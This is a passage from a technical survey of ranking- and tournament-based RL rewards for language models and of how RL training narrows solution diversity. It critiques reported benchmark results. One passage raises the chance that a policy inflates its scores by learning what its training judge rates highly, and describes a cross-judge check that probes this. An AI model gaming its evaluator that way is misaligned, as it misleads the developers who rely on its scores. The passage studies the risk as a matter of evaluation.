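The travel win rate was 49.8% with one retrieved skill, 55.4% with three and 43.6% with six, which was only 2.4 points above the version with no memory. Zhang and colleagues attribute the drop at six skills to redundant advice that distracts the model. Six sets of instructions may also leave the agent less room to adapt its plan to the request. Raising the weight on utility, which reflects a skill's past success, from zero to 0.2 improved the win rate from 51.7% to 55.4%, but higher weights lowered it slightly.

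None of these experiments measured the variety of the plans, so they can't show whether the agent explored less. Giving the retrieved skills to only half of each group could be one way to find out. The other half would still be free to try something else, and the difference in win rates between the halves would show whether a skill helps, without relying on the judge's opinion of which skills the winner used.

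## Repeated tournaments for research reports: Tournament-GRPO

ArenaRL seeds its bracket so that strong rollouts don't meet too early. *Tournament-GRPO* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) instead draws the bracket at random and runs the whole tournament several times. With eight rollouts, ArenaRL's seeding takes seven comparisons, as many as one extra random knockout.

The idea comes from document search. In *TourRank* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a language model ranks search results by comparing documents in groups over several tournaments. Each document earns a point for every round it survives, and the total points determine the final order. Yang and colleagues use the same scoring method to train an agent that searches the web and writes long reports.

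### From points to advantages

For each question, the policy produces eight rollouts. The program shuffles them and splits them into small groups, and a judge picks a fixed number of winners from each group. Every winner earns one point and enters the next round, where the program shuffles again. The tournament stops when few enough rollouts remain, and the program runs it $M$ times from the start. If $s_i$ is the total number of points that rollout $i$ has earned, and $L$ and $H$ are the lowest and highest totals in the group, its tournament reward is

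$$\frac{s_i-L}{H-L}$$

This rescales the totals to run from 0 to 1. A format reward adds 1 if the rollout follows the required format and 0 if it doesn't, so a first-placed rollout in the wrong format earns no more than a last-placed one in the right format. GRPO then standardises the sums as usual. When all eight rollouts follow the format, standardisation cancels both the rescaling and the format reward, leaving only the relative points.

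In a knockout tournament of eight rollouts with two per match, the champion wins three matches and gets 3 points. The losing finalist gets 2, the two semi-final losers get 1 each, and the four first-round losers get 0. The mean is 0.875 and the standard deviation is 1.053, so the advantages are about 2.02 for the champion, 1.07 for the losing finalist, 0.12 for each semi-final loser and −0.83 for each first-round loser. ArenaRL would give the champion an advantage of only 1.53, because it converts places into evenly spaced rewards.

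Yang and colleagues also tried groups of four with two winners each. Eight rollouts are narrowed to four and then two, which share first place. The points are 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, and the advantages are 1.51 for the top two, 0.30 for the next two and −0.90 for the rest.

### The luck of the draw

If the judge always picks the better of two reports, the best report wins every knockout, but the second-best report's result depends on the draw. It has a 4/7 chance of reaching the final, a 2/7 chance of losing in the semi-final, and a 1/7 chance of losing to the best report in the first round. If it loses in the first round, it gets −0.83, the same as the worst report.

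Repeating the tournament makes such accidents matter less. With two tournaments, the second-best report has a 1 in 49 chance of losing in the first round both times. With four, its chance of losing in the first round every time is 1 in 2,401. Repeating the tournament also separates the four reports that a single knockout leaves tied for last place.

The table shows how the advantages change when the number of repeats is very large. One column is for a judge that is always right, and another is for a judge that picks the better report 70% of the time, with independent errors in each match. "Place" means where a report finished in the column for one knockout, and the report's true rank in the other columns.

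| Place | One knockout | Many repeats, judge always right | Many repeats, judge right 70% | Evenly spaced ranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.02 | 2.32 | 1.83 | 1.53 |
| 2 | 1.07 | 0.61 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| 3 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.48 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 0.12 | −0.21 | 0.01 | 0.22 |
| 5 | −0.83 | −0.46 | −0.38 | −0.22 |
| 6 | −0.83 | −0.64 | −0.72 | −0.65 |
| 7 | −0.83 | −0.80 | −1.01 | −1.09 |
| 8 | −0.83 | −0.96 | −1.27 | −1.53 |

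The steepness of the reward depends on the judge's consistency as well as on the designer's choices. When the judge makes mistakes, different reports win different tournaments, and repeating the tournament flattens the reward curve until rewards are almost evenly spaced by rank. Repeats with a perfect judge smooth the steps in the curve but widen the best report's lead, because it earns 3 points every time while the second-best averages 1.43.

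In practice, the judge's errors are correlated across matches. Yang and colleagues run the judge at temperature 0, so it will usually make the same mistake when it sees the same two reports in the same order. Shuffling changes the order, which should reduce position bias, but no number of repeats would remove a consistent preference for longer reports.

The judge was inconsistent in one logged example, a question about sanitation in South African housing. The program ran two knockouts, and the highest total was 3 points out of a possible 6. The champion of each knockout gets 3 points, so two different reports must have won, and each must have lost its first match in the other knockout. A judge with a consistent order of preference would have picked the same champion twice.

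### Why the training reward can't show progress

The reward from a single knockout ($M=1$) has a fixed average, like Pref-GRPO's win rate. The eight reports always earn seven points in total, so the average reward is 7/24, or about 0.29.

With repeated knockouts, the average can change, but not because the reports get better. If one report wins both of two knockouts and another wins no matches, the average is again 0.29. It was 0.58 in the sanitation example because the rescaling divides by the highest total, which was 3 there instead of 6. A rising curve could therefore mean that the judge's choices have become less consistent, perhaps because the reports have become more alike. The format reward also raises the curve while the policy learns the required structure.

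Yang and colleagues use the reward curve only to check that the reward computation is working. To measure progress, they test saved versions of the policy on DeepResearch Bench, the benchmark of 100 expert-written research tasks that also served as an outside test for ArenaFlow. Its scores are relative too, but the opponent stays the same. As Du, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *DeepResearch Bench*, explain, a judge marks each report alongside a fixed reference report, and the score is

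$$100\cdot\frac{S_{\text{report}}}{S_{\text{report}}+S_{\text{reference}}}$$

A score of 50 means the report is rated as good as the reference. Google's Gemini Deep Research produced the reference reports in April 2025, and the *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) still used them in September 2026.

### Results by number of repeats and group size

The policy was Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model with web search and a page reader. GPT-4o wrote five to seven criteria in advance for each training question. The judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, received the question, the criteria and the competing reports, and returned only the numbers identifying the winners. The same model also judged the reports on the benchmark. The table gives overall scores after the first epoch (one pass through the training data, at step 600) and the second (step 1,100).

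| Repeats ($M$) | Groups of 2, epoch 1 | Groups of 2, epoch 2 | Groups of 4, epoch 1 | Groups of 4, epoch 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42.40 | 50.20 | 48.79 | 53.14 |
| 2 | 51.01 | 52.96 | 49.99 | 53.64 |
| 3 | 52.28 | 47.81 | 42.60 | 46.04 |
| 4 | 46.33 | 55.04 | 49.90 | 50.32 |
| 8 | 46.98 | 53.84 | 41.17 | 55.09 |
| Average | 47.80 | 51.97 | 46.49 | 51.65 |

The untrained policy scored 32.13. Using each report's win rate against all the others as the reward, as in Pref-GRPO, raised the score to 46.25 after the first epoch and 50.57 after the second. GDPO, a variant of GRPO that normalises several rewards separately, went from 40.61 to 50.71 with pointwise scores for each criterion. Plain GRPO with one overall score per report reached 38.60 and then fell to 32.14, about the same as the untrained policy.

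The paper's main claim is that Tournament-GRPO beats the strongest baseline by 4.52 points. That figure is the difference between its score of 55.09 and pairwise comparison's 50.57. But the strongest baseline in the same table is GDPO, at 50.71, so the gain should be 4.38 points.

The choice of 55.09 matters more than this slip, because that score is the best of ten tournament settings. The ten settings average 51.81 after the second epoch, only 1.1 points above GDPO, and four of them scored below both GDPO and pairwise comparison. Their standard deviation is 3.1, so if all the settings were equally good and differed only by chance, the best of ten would typically be about 4.8 points above the average. The actual best is 3.3 points above it. Yang and colleagues couldn't use the training reward to choose $M$, so they compared settings on the same benchmark that they used for the headline result.

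### Do more repeats help?

Training scores do not rise steadily with the number of repeats, $M$. With groups of two, three repeats gave the best result after the first epoch and the worst after the second. With groups of four, eight repeats gave the worst result after the first epoch and the best after the second. If repeats only removed the effect of chance in how groups are drawn, scores should rise with $M$ and level off. Quality did rise steadily when Chen and colleagues sorted search results, from 66.2 with one tournament to 69.5 with two and 71.6 with ten, on a standard measure of how well the top ten documents are chosen and ordered.

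Yang and colleagues explain this by saying that knockouts between two reports work well early in training, when some reports are clearly bad, while groups of four give a gentler signal once the reports are closer in quality. The averages don't support this explanation, since groups of two are slightly ahead after both epochs. It also doesn't explain why three repeats should do so much worse than two or four.

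Chance differences between training runs are a simpler explanation. Each result comes from a single run, and repeating the runs would take a lot of compute, since each took between about 1,700 and 3,650 GPU-hours. Yang and colleagues evaluated some of the trained policies three times and found standard deviations of 0.1 or less. This shows that the evaluation is repeatable, but a second training run with a different random seed could still score several points higher or lower.

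Results from longer training give some support for repeating tournaments. With groups of two, a single tournament reached 51.91 after a third epoch, whereas four repeats reached 54.46 and eight reached 55.34 at step 1,600. Scores rose with the number of repeats, as expected, although each result again comes from one run.

Each repeat also reduces the tournament's efficiency advantage over pairwise comparison. A knockout of eight reports takes seven judge calls, so four repeats take 28, the same number as comparing every pair. The highest-scoring setting in the table, groups of four with eight repeats, takes only 24 calls, but each call contains four reports, so the judge reads 96 reports per question, compared with 56 for all pairs. Groups of two with two repeats need half the calls of pairwise comparison and scored higher than it after both epochs, which makes this setting a better argument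 for the method than the highest-scoring one.

### Whether the gains are real

A policy trained and tested with the same judge can score higher by learning what that judge rates highly. Yang and colleagues checked for this by having a different model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, score the policies from the end of the first epoch (step 600). The four tournament settings they tested scored between 38.64 and 43.06, compared with 35.50 for pairwise comparison and 33.53 for the best pointwise method, so the lead over pairwise comparison was not just an effect of the training judge. But GDPO and pairwise comparison caught up with many of the tournament settings after step 600, so this check doesn't cover the headline result.

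The absolute scores are less trustworthy. A score of 55 would put a 7-billion-parameter model ahead of the Gemini reports it is measured against. Using Gemini 2.5 Pro, the benchmark's official judge, Du and colleagues scored Gemini Deep Research at 48.88 and OpenAI's equivalent at 46.98. ArenaFlow's 8-billion-parameter agent later scored 43.2 with the same judge. Scores from different judges aren't comparable, and even the second Qwen judge scored every tournament policy well below the reference.

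Yang and colleagues report no human evaluation. Du and colleagues compared their official judge with human experts, and it agreed with them on 71% of pairs of reports, slightly more often than the experts agreed with one another. That result doesn't carry over to a different judge. The benchmark also tests whether cited pages support the claims in a report, but neither Yang and colleagues nor the LongCat report used that test. For someone relying on a research report, a false citation can matter more than a gap in coverage, but in a tournament it is only one possible reason for losing a match.

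The advantage over pointwise scores looks more robust. It held for most tournament settings with the original model and judge, and for all four settings tested with a smaller policy and with a different judge. On HealthBench-Professional, a medical benchmark, four tournament settings scored between 51.05 and 52.54, higher than every pointwise method. Only the setting with two repeats beat pairwise comparison, which scored 51.69.

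It isn't clear why a tournament would beat a full set of comparisons, since both use the same judge and the full set contains at least as much information about the order of the eight reports. If the lead is real, it may come from the steeper reward for first place. To test this, one could rank the reports using all 28 comparisons and then assign the knockout's rewards by rank.

### Variety among the reports

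Yang and colleagues didn't measure how varied the reports were, or how varied the searches behind them were. In a single knockout, the champion receives 61% of the group's positive advantage, compared with 44% under evenly spaced ranks. A rare approach that wins would therefore spread faster than under GOPO, as would a common approach that wins regularly.

A single knockout gives good reports that don't win a lower advantage than evenly spaced ranks would. With a consistent judge, the second-best of eight reports averages 0.53 across the possible draws, about half of the 1.09 it would get from ranks. The fourth-best averages −0.18 instead of 0.22, so training discourages it even though it is in the better half of the group. Groups of four should give a strong second approach more credit, because a consistent judge always advances the two best reports together, and they get the same reward.

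## Ranks combined with a correctness check: RLRR

Tournaments suit tasks such as research reports, where no program can check the result. *From Absolute to Relative* (Niu, He and colleagues, 2026) also uses ranks on tasks that a program can check, mainly mathematics and logic puzzles. Its method, Reinforcement Learning with Relative Rewards (RLRR), keeps the check and adds a ranking to separate answers that received the same mark.

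### Groups without a signal

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which all rewards are equal. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, the probability of such a group is, as *ThinkPrior* (2026) sets out,

$$p^G+(1-p)^G$$

The chance that all eight attempts in a group are correct is below 1% for a problem that the policy solves half the time, 43% for one it solves 90% of the time and 92% for one it solves 99% of the time. Very hard problems also tend to produce groups in which every attempt gets the same correctness result, because all the answers are wrong. In *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026), an untrained model got only 0.08% of its answers to school mathematics problems right under one prompt, so more than 99% of groups of eight would contain only wrong answers.

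Niu and colleagues found that the share of prompts with mixed results fell below 40% late in training. The groups sampled for the other prompts take as much compute but add nothing to the reward signal. If the objective includes a KL penalty, that penalty dominates the update for these groups, as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) found on 190 problems that a model always solved or always failed.

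DAPO, a variant of GRPO, discards these groups. *COPO* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) objects that this wastes most of the data for small models, which often fail every attempt. It compares the success rate on each prompt with the batch average, so all answers to an easy prompt get the same positive advantage and all answers to a hard one get the same negative advantage. RLRR instead compares the answers to a single prompt with each other.

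### The two rewards

RLRR's hybrid reward adds a small bonus for rank to the result of the check:

$$r_i=c_i+\tau\tanh\left(\frac{\rho_{\max}}{\rho(i)}-1\right)$$

Here $c_i$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, $\rho(i)$ is the answer's rank, with 1 for the best, and $\rho_{\max}$ is the rank of the last-placed answer. Since $\tanh$ rises from 0 towards 1, the bonus is always less than $\tau$, which Niu and colleagues set to 0.1. A correct answer therefore always earns more than a wrong one.

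The pure rank reward leaves out $c_i$ and uses the same evenly spaced values from 1 to 0 as ArenaRL. Niu and colleagues use it for writing, which has no correctness check. They also test it on mathematics, where correctness still affects the ranking.

With the hybrid reward and $\tau=0.1$, four correct answers to the same problem get the following values.

| Rank | Reward | Reward minus average | Divided by standard deviation |
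|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.100 | 0.048 | 1.23 |
| 2 | 1.076 | 0.024 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 1.032 | −0.020 | −0.51 |
| 4 | 1.000 | −0.052 | −1.35 |

Dividing by the standard deviation cancels $\tau$, so the last column would be the same with $\tau=0.001$. With this division, a group of four correct answers produces advantages as large as those of a group with two wrong answers. The bonus is a small correction in an all-correct group only without the division. Niu and colleagues describe the division as optional and don't say whether their main experiments used it.

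RLRR uses $\tanh$ to favour the top-ranked answers, but the curve is nearly flat at the top. In a group of eight, the first three bonuses are 0.100, 0.0995 and 0.093, and the largest drop comes between fourth and fifth place. Two strong approaches therefore get almost equal rewards, whereas a knockout tournament would favour one of them heavily.

For an agent, the correctness check could test whether the family gets home on the last train. Under the hybrid reward with standardisation, the only working plan in a group of eight gets an advantage of 2.63, and the seven failures get between −0.24 and −0.53. If all eight plans work, the best one gets only 1.12. So unlike a pure rank reward, the hybrid reward reflects one important difference in value, if someone can write a program to check it.

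### How RLRR orders the answers

The ranks come from a listwise ranking model, a language model that reads four answers together and predicts their order directly. For the reasoning tasks, Niu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 25,000 examples. Each example ranked correct answers above wrong ones, and scores from a conventional pointwise reward model set the order within each group. If the reward model had scored a wrong answer above a correct one, a stronger language model supplied the ranking instead. Many of the ranking model's preferences among correct answers therefore come from the pointwise model.

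A group of eight needs two calls, one for each set of four. The program then sorts all eight answers by correctness, breaking ties first by length (shorter first, in bands of 2,048 tokens) and then by the model's ranking. Because the model never compares answers from different sets, the best answer in a weak set can rank above a better answer that came second in a strong set.

RLRR puts correctness first, so its rankings depend on how accurate the check is. Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Hybrid Reinforcement*, tested several checking programs on answers to problems whose solutions are hard to verify. One common program accepted only 38.6% of the correct answers, and the best accepted 68.4%. RLRR would rank the rejected answers below every accepted one, even if they were correct but in an unexpected format.

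### When a correct answer comes last

When every solution in a group is correct, GRPO gives them all zero advantage, but a ranking must put one of them last. Suppose seven solutions to a geometry problem use coordinates and one uses an unusual argument about angles. If the ranking model ranks the familiar method higher, the unusual solution gets an advantage of −1.58 with standardisation, even though it is correct. Training on problems that the policy already solves reliably would then keep pushing it towards one method.

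Niu and colleagues limit this by clipping the advantages:

$$A_i^{\text{clip}}=\begin{cases}\max(A_i,-0.001) & \text{if the answer is correct}\\ \min(A_i,\,0.001) & \text{if it is wrong}\end{cases}$$

With the hybrid reward, $\tau=0.1$ and groups of eight, correct answers need the protection of clipping only when all eight are correct. A single wrong answer lowers the group's average enough to give every correct answer a positive advantage. The pure rank reward needs clipping more often. With seven correct answers and one wrong one, it would discourage the correct answers ranked fifth, sixth and seventh if their advantages weren't clipped.

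*Think Twice* (2026) gives evidence that penalising correct answers harms training. It gave correct answers a reward of 1 if they were no longer than the group's median correct answer and 0.5 if they were longer. Once more than two thirds of a group were correct, every long correct answer had a negative advantage, and the paper attributes a decline in training to this penalty on valid derivations. It then kept the advantages of correct answers from falling below zero, which is nearly the same as RLRR's clipping.

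Clipping slows the loss of variety but doesn't prevent it, because probabilities must add up to one. As a simplified example, suppose a policy uses four correct methods equally often and the ranking model always puts them in the same order. Each update multiplies a method's share by $\exp(0.1A_i)$, where $A_i$ is its standardised advantage in a group of four, and then rescales the shares to add up to 100%.

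| Method's rank | Start | 10 updates, no clipping | 10 updates, clipping | 50 updates, clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 56% | 47% | 95% |
| 2 | 25% | 30% | 26% | 5% |
| 3 | 25% | 10% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 4 | 25% | 4% | 14% | 0.2% |

The last two methods lose ground only because the first two gain. After 50 updates they have almost disappeared anyway.

In all-correct groups, clipping leaves almost nothing except positive reinforcement, which may preserve variety less well than penalties would. *CoRPO* (Garg, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites experiments in which only penalising wrong answers improved pass@k at every $k$, while only reinforcing correct answers reduced diversity. In all-wrong groups, RLRR's clipping leaves only the penalties, so the least bad answer gets almost no reinforcement, whereas ArenaRL would give it the highest reward in the group.

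A developer could also rank the wrong answers and leave the correct ones tied. Tao and colleagues tested a similar method, which adds a reward model's scores, rescaled to a narrow range, to the result of the correctness check. Grading the wrong answers helped more than grading the correct ones. When correct answers all received the same reward and wrong answers received graded rewards, accuracy on hard-to-verify problems rose from 62.2% to 68.4%. Some of that gain may come from correct answers that had failed the check.

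### The preference for short answers

RLRR ranks solutions by length before quality, so a correct solution of 3,500 tokens ranks below every correct solution of 1,000 tokens, however good its reasoning. Niu and colleagues added this rule because reward models tend to favour long answers. But the rule also consistently disadvantages any method that needs more steps.

In tests by Niu and colleagues, removing the length rule slightly raised average accuracy, from 55.4% to 55.6%, and lengthened answers by about 6%. They defend the rule by arguing that the version without it loses the most accuracy when answers have to be short, but their figures don't support this. With a limit of about 8,000 tokens, both versions lost 2.0 points, leaving the version without the rule slightly ahead, at 53.6% to 53.4%.

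The RLRR paper also gives an example of clearer reasoning, a geometry problem that RLRR's policy solved in 6,136 tokens and GRPO's in 7,082. Both policies used coordinates and the same area formula, so the example shows a shorter solution but not a different approach. A designer who wanted variety could instead break ties in favour of rare correct solutions.

### Results on mathematics, logic and writing

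Niu and colleagues trained two reasoning models, with 1.5 and 8 billion parameters, and compared RLRR with GRPO, DAPO, Dr. GRPO and GPG. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) explains that Dr. GRPO leaves out the division by the standard deviation. GPG also leaves it out. The table gives average accuracy in per cent on eight mathematics and two logic benchmarks.

| Method | Maths, 1.5B | Logic, 1.5B | Tokens, 1.5B | Maths, 8B | Logic, 8B | Tokens, 8B |
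|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 52.3 | 7.4 | 10,050 | 61.6 | 32.4 | 7,871 |
| GRPO | 53.4 | 12.5 | 6,943 | 62.9 | 54.3 | 6,567 |
| Dr. GRPO | 53.7 | 11.7 | 7,025 | 63.0 | 49.0 | 6,466 |
| DAPO | 54.0 | 17.6 | 9,536 | 64.2 | 63.3 | 5,871 |
| GPG | 54.2 | 13.0 | 8,548 | 63.0 | 51.7 | 6,920 |
| RLRR, hybrid | 55.4 | 24.8 | 6,484 | 65.9 | 64.8 | 5,025 |
| RLRR, pure ranks | 55.5 | 18.8 | 6,727 | 64.1 | 61.9 | 5,287 |

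The hybrid reward beat all four baselines on both models, and its lead was largest on logic puzzles with the smaller model. Ranks alone did about as well on mathematics with the smaller model but slightly worse than DAPO with the larger one.

The quality of the ranking explains only part of the gain. In one test on four mathematics benchmarks, GRPO averaged 36.3%, and using the ranking model raised this to 38.0%. Ranking correct answers above wrong ones but otherwise at random gave 37.5%, which is about 70% of the same improvement.

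Clipping may be the reason, because it stops the advantages in a uniform group from adding up to zero. With standardisation, they average about +0.45 in an all-correct group of eight and about −0.45 in an all-wrong one. Even a random order then restores information about correctness that GRPO removes when it subtracts the group's average. But when Niu and colleagues tried a simpler way of restoring it, replacing the group's average with a fixed baseline, performance dropped and training became unstable.

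RLRR's advantage also depends on group size. With groups of four, eight and 16, its lead over GRPO was 0.4, 1.0 and 0.0 points. Niu and colleagues explain that larger groups are less often uniform, so GRPO wastes less data. That fits the result for 16, but by the same reasoning the lead should have been largest with groups of four, and it was larger with eight. The practical case for RLRR is computational efficiency. With eight answers per prompt it scored 55.3%, almost the same as GRPO with 16, and the ranking model added only about 9% to the computing time of rule-based training.

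On writing tasks, Niu and colleagues first converted the scores of two existing reward models to ranks, which raised WritingBench results from 72.9 to 73.6 and from 73.1 to 74.7. With their own ranking model, the result was 81.3. As with Pref-GRPO, changing the judge mattered much more than replacing scores with ranks.

None of these experiments measured pass@k, entropy or the number of different solutions. Niu and colleagues sampled 32 answers to each problem in two of the benchmarks but reported only average accuracy. They could have used the same samples to check whether RLRR solved more problems at least once or just solved the same ones more often.

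### Graded scores as a series of thresholds: ODRPO

A score from 1 to 10 contains more information than a pass or fail, but it can be very noisy. *ODRPO* (Patel, Wang and Dhillon, 2026) had a 30-billion-parameter judge score the same eight answers to each of 1,000 prompts 16 times. The median agreement between the resulting rankings was only 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means the same order every time.

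Their method, Ordinal Decomposition for Robust Policy Optimization (ODRPO), turns the score into a series of yes-or-no questions: is it at least 2, at least 3, and so on? It computes an advantage for each threshold and adds them up:

$$A_i=\sum_{k}\frac{\mathbf{1}[r_i\ge k]-\mu_k}{\sqrt{\mu_k(1-\mu_k)}}$$

Here $\mu_k$ is the share of the group that reaches threshold $k$. A threshold contributes nothing if every answer reaches it or none does, so a group with equal scores still gives no signal. An outlier affects only the thresholds it crosses, and the differences between the other answers stay the same.

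Unlike a rank, the sum also reflects how much scores differ. Suppose seven itineraries score 8 and one scores 7 because of a dull lunch. GRPO and ODRPO both give the weaker plan −2.65. If the weaker plan scores 2 because the family misses the last train, GRPO still gives it −2.65, but ODRPO gives it −15.9 because it fails six thresholds instead of one. Patel and colleagues then rescale the advantages across the whole batch, which preserves this six-to-one ratio. A good plan gets the same large penalty if the judge gives it a 2 by mistake.

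Patel and colleagues also tried weighting the thresholds. The version with the highest average score gives less weight to thresholds below the group's median, which reduces the missed train's penalty from six times the dull lunch's to about 2.7 times. With this version, the average over three benchmarks of factual grounding, chat and instruction-following rose from 46.9% under GRPO to 48.1% for a 7-billion-parameter model, and from 44.2% to 44.9% for a smaller one. Patel and colleagues didn't measure diversity either.

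## Loss of diversity in training and a reward for unlikely solutions

The experiments with GOPO, tournaments and RLRR didn't measure diversity, but several other groups have measured it in training runs that reward only success. Diversity is easier to measure in these runs because researchers can count how many problems a policy ever solves and how many different answers it gives.

### How narrowing spreads to unsolved problems

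Song and colleagues counted all the attempts made over a training run, so a run that makes 16 attempts at each question per epoch has made 160 at each question after ten epochs. They compared how many questions the run had solved at least once with how many an untrained copy of the model solved in the same number of attempts. GRPO was ahead at first because it quickly learned the questions within its reach, but its progress slowed and it ended up solving fewer of the training questions than the untrained model.

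The policy also gave fewer different answers to questions it had never solved, which is harder to explain. GRPO gets no reward signal from a question when every attempt at it fails, so if training on one question didn't affect the others, the policy would keep answering unsolved questions as it did before training. But a single network answers every question, so a habit of settling on one approach can spread from questions where it works to questions where it fails. Song and colleagues call this the transfer of diversity degradation.

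The next table compares GRPO's best results during training with its results at the end. The figures are percentages on test problems, averaged over three runs.

| Model and training questions | pass@1, best | pass@1, end | pass@32, best | pass@32, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 8B, easier | 23.1 | 21.5 | 46.5 | 39.5 |
| Llama 8B, harder | 21.8 | 19.6 | 47.4 | 36.2 |
| Qwen 7B, easier | 38.5 | 38.1 | 63.4 | 59.3 |
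| Qwen 7B, harder | 40.3 | 39.9 | 62.7 | 58.0 |

Some decline from a peak is expected by chance, but pass@32 fell by 4 to 11 points while pass@1 fell by at most about 2. A developer who tracked only single-attempt accuracy would have missed most of the loss.

### Does training add new abilities?

If a model needed 200 attempts to solve a problem before training and needs one afterwards, it may have learned something new or merely become more likely to produce a solution it already had. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argued for the second explanation. They tested models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning before and after reinforcement learning, allowing up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models solved more problems when given few attempts, but the original models overtook them as the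 number of attempts grew. On one mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-parameter model solved about 9% more of the problems before training than after it, with 128 attempts at each.

Yue and colleagues also followed one GRPO run on competition mathematics with a 7-billion-parameter model. The figures are percentages.

| Training step | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
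|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9 | 67.2 | 10.2 | 69.1 |
| 150 | 26.1 | 66.3 | 25.1 | 68.3 |
| 300 | 33.6 | 65.3 | 27.1 | 66.6 |
| 450 | 42.5 | 64.3 | 28.3 | 63.9 |

Most of the improvement on test problems came early, with little loss of variety. The first 150 steps raised pass@1 by 14.9 points and lowered pass@256 by 0.8. The next 300 steps raised pass@1 by only 3.2 points and lowered pass@256 by 4.4, so stopping early would have avoided most of the drop in pass@256.

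The trained model also solved few problems that the original couldn't. Of the 30 problems in the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the original model solved 23 and the trained one solved 19, all of which the original had also solved. In a set of about 50 programming problems, the original solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the original hadn't. Which problems a model solves depends partly on luck, since a model that solves a problem once in every thousand attempts on average has only a 64% chance of solving it within 1,024 attempts.

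A model with hundreds of attempts may guess the right answer, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind the correct answers to the hardest problems. On school mathematics, each model solved 25 such problems. The original model gave at least one valid derivation for 24 of them, and the trained model did so for 23. Programming tests, which are much harder to pass by guessing, showed the same overall pattern.

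Less random sampling explains only part of the loss. When Yue and colleagues raised the trained model's temperature until its entropy matched the original model's, pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the original's. By contrast, a model trained to imitate a stronger model's solutions beat the model it started from at every number of attempts. It learned new strategies from the stronger model, whereas GRPO can reinforce only what the policy itself produces.

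Yue and colleagues also found that training with a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.001) gave about the same pass@1 as training without one, but a much lower pass@128. In the theorem-proving experiments described below, a coefficient of 0.1 stopped pass@k from declining. The experiments differed in tasks and models as well as coefficients, so they don't show whether the penalty preserves variety in general.

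Other researchers dispute the broader conclusion. *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (Oh, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes replies that found prolonged training expanded what a model could solve, and others that found the result depended on the training data. Judging by its title, *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) answers yes to Yue and colleagues' question when training follows a curriculum.

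Part of the disagreement is about what counts as a new ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that even random typing would eventually produce a correct solution, given astronomically many attempts. A strategy that appears once in a million attempts is useless to most principals, so training that makes it appear once in ten gives them something new in practice. The results are therefore more informative when stated for a given number of attempts. Within the range tested, training usually helped a principal who takes the first answer and often hurt one who can run hundreds of attempts and check them all.

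### Narrowing in agents

Most of this evidence comes from mathematics and programming, where the original model has already seen many solutions. Training might matter more for agents, which have to learn how to use tools. To test this, Oh and colleagues compared 14 pairs of openly available models, before and after their developers' post-training, on three benchmarks that require several rounds of tool use. One benchmark, WebShop, simulates shopping on a website. The table shows how often a 31-billion-parameter Gemma model completed each WebShop task in 128 attempts.

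| Result over 128 attempts | Before post-training (% of tasks) | After post-training (% of tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Always succeeded | 0.0 | 26.0 |
| Sometimes succeeded | 87.6 | 30.0 |
| Never succeeded | 12.4 | 44.0 |

Post-training made the agent reliable on a quarter of the tasks but more than tripled the share it never completed. The original model overtook the post-trained one after about three attempts. With a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model, the original version still hadn't caught up after 128 attempts, so post-training harmed the smaller model much less.

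To summarise such results, Oh and colleagues measure how much a model gains from repeated attempts:

$$S(K)=\frac{P_K-\bar P}{1-P_1}$$

Here $P_k$ is pass@k, and $\bar P$ is the average of $P_1$ to $P_{K-1}$. The sharpening tax is the original model's value of $S(K)$ minus the post-trained model's value. With 128 attempts, the tax was positive in 36 of 42 combinations of model and benchmark. But a model that solves the same tasks in fewer attempts also has a positive tax, so post-training didn't necessarily reduce the number of solvable tasks in all 36.

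Factors other than reinforcement learning also affect the comparison. The developers haven't fully disclosed their training methods, which may include imitation. The original models used a special prompt and a lenient interface for tool calls, which raised their average pass@32 on one benchmark from 15% to 49%. The post-trained models used each benchmark's standard setup because they performed worse with the special one.

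Oh and colleagues' own training runs are better evidence about the algorithms. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on two small games: Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes to target squares, and FrozenLake, where the player crosses a slippery grid. The figures are percentages averaged over five runs.

| Training | Sokoban, pass@1 | Sokoban, pass@128 | FrozenLake, pass@1 | FrozenLake, pass@128 |
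|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.7 | 76.6 | 26.3 | 89.1 |
| PPO | 46.5 | 55.0 | 63.7 | 74.1 |
| GRPO | 36.5 | 55.3 | 63.4 | 77.8 |
| PPO, adjusted temperature | 61.1 | 69.7 | 65.0 | 80.0 |
| GRPO, adjusted temperature | 39.1 | 72.5 | 67.3 | 81.2 |

GRPO reduced pass@128 by 21 points on Sokoban and 11 on FrozenLake. PPO (Proximal Policy Optimization) reduced it by about as much or more without comparing rollouts within a group, so those comparisons can't be the only cause of the loss of diversity.

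The last two rows use a method that changes how the program samples rollouts, without changing the reward. It estimates the policy's success rate $p$ on each task from recent results and sets the temperature to

$$T=\tau^{h(p)},\qquad h(p)=\begin{cases}(\tilde p-p)/\tilde p & \text{if } p\le\tilde p\\ (\tilde p-p)/(1-\tilde p) & \text{if } p>\tilde p\end{cases}$$

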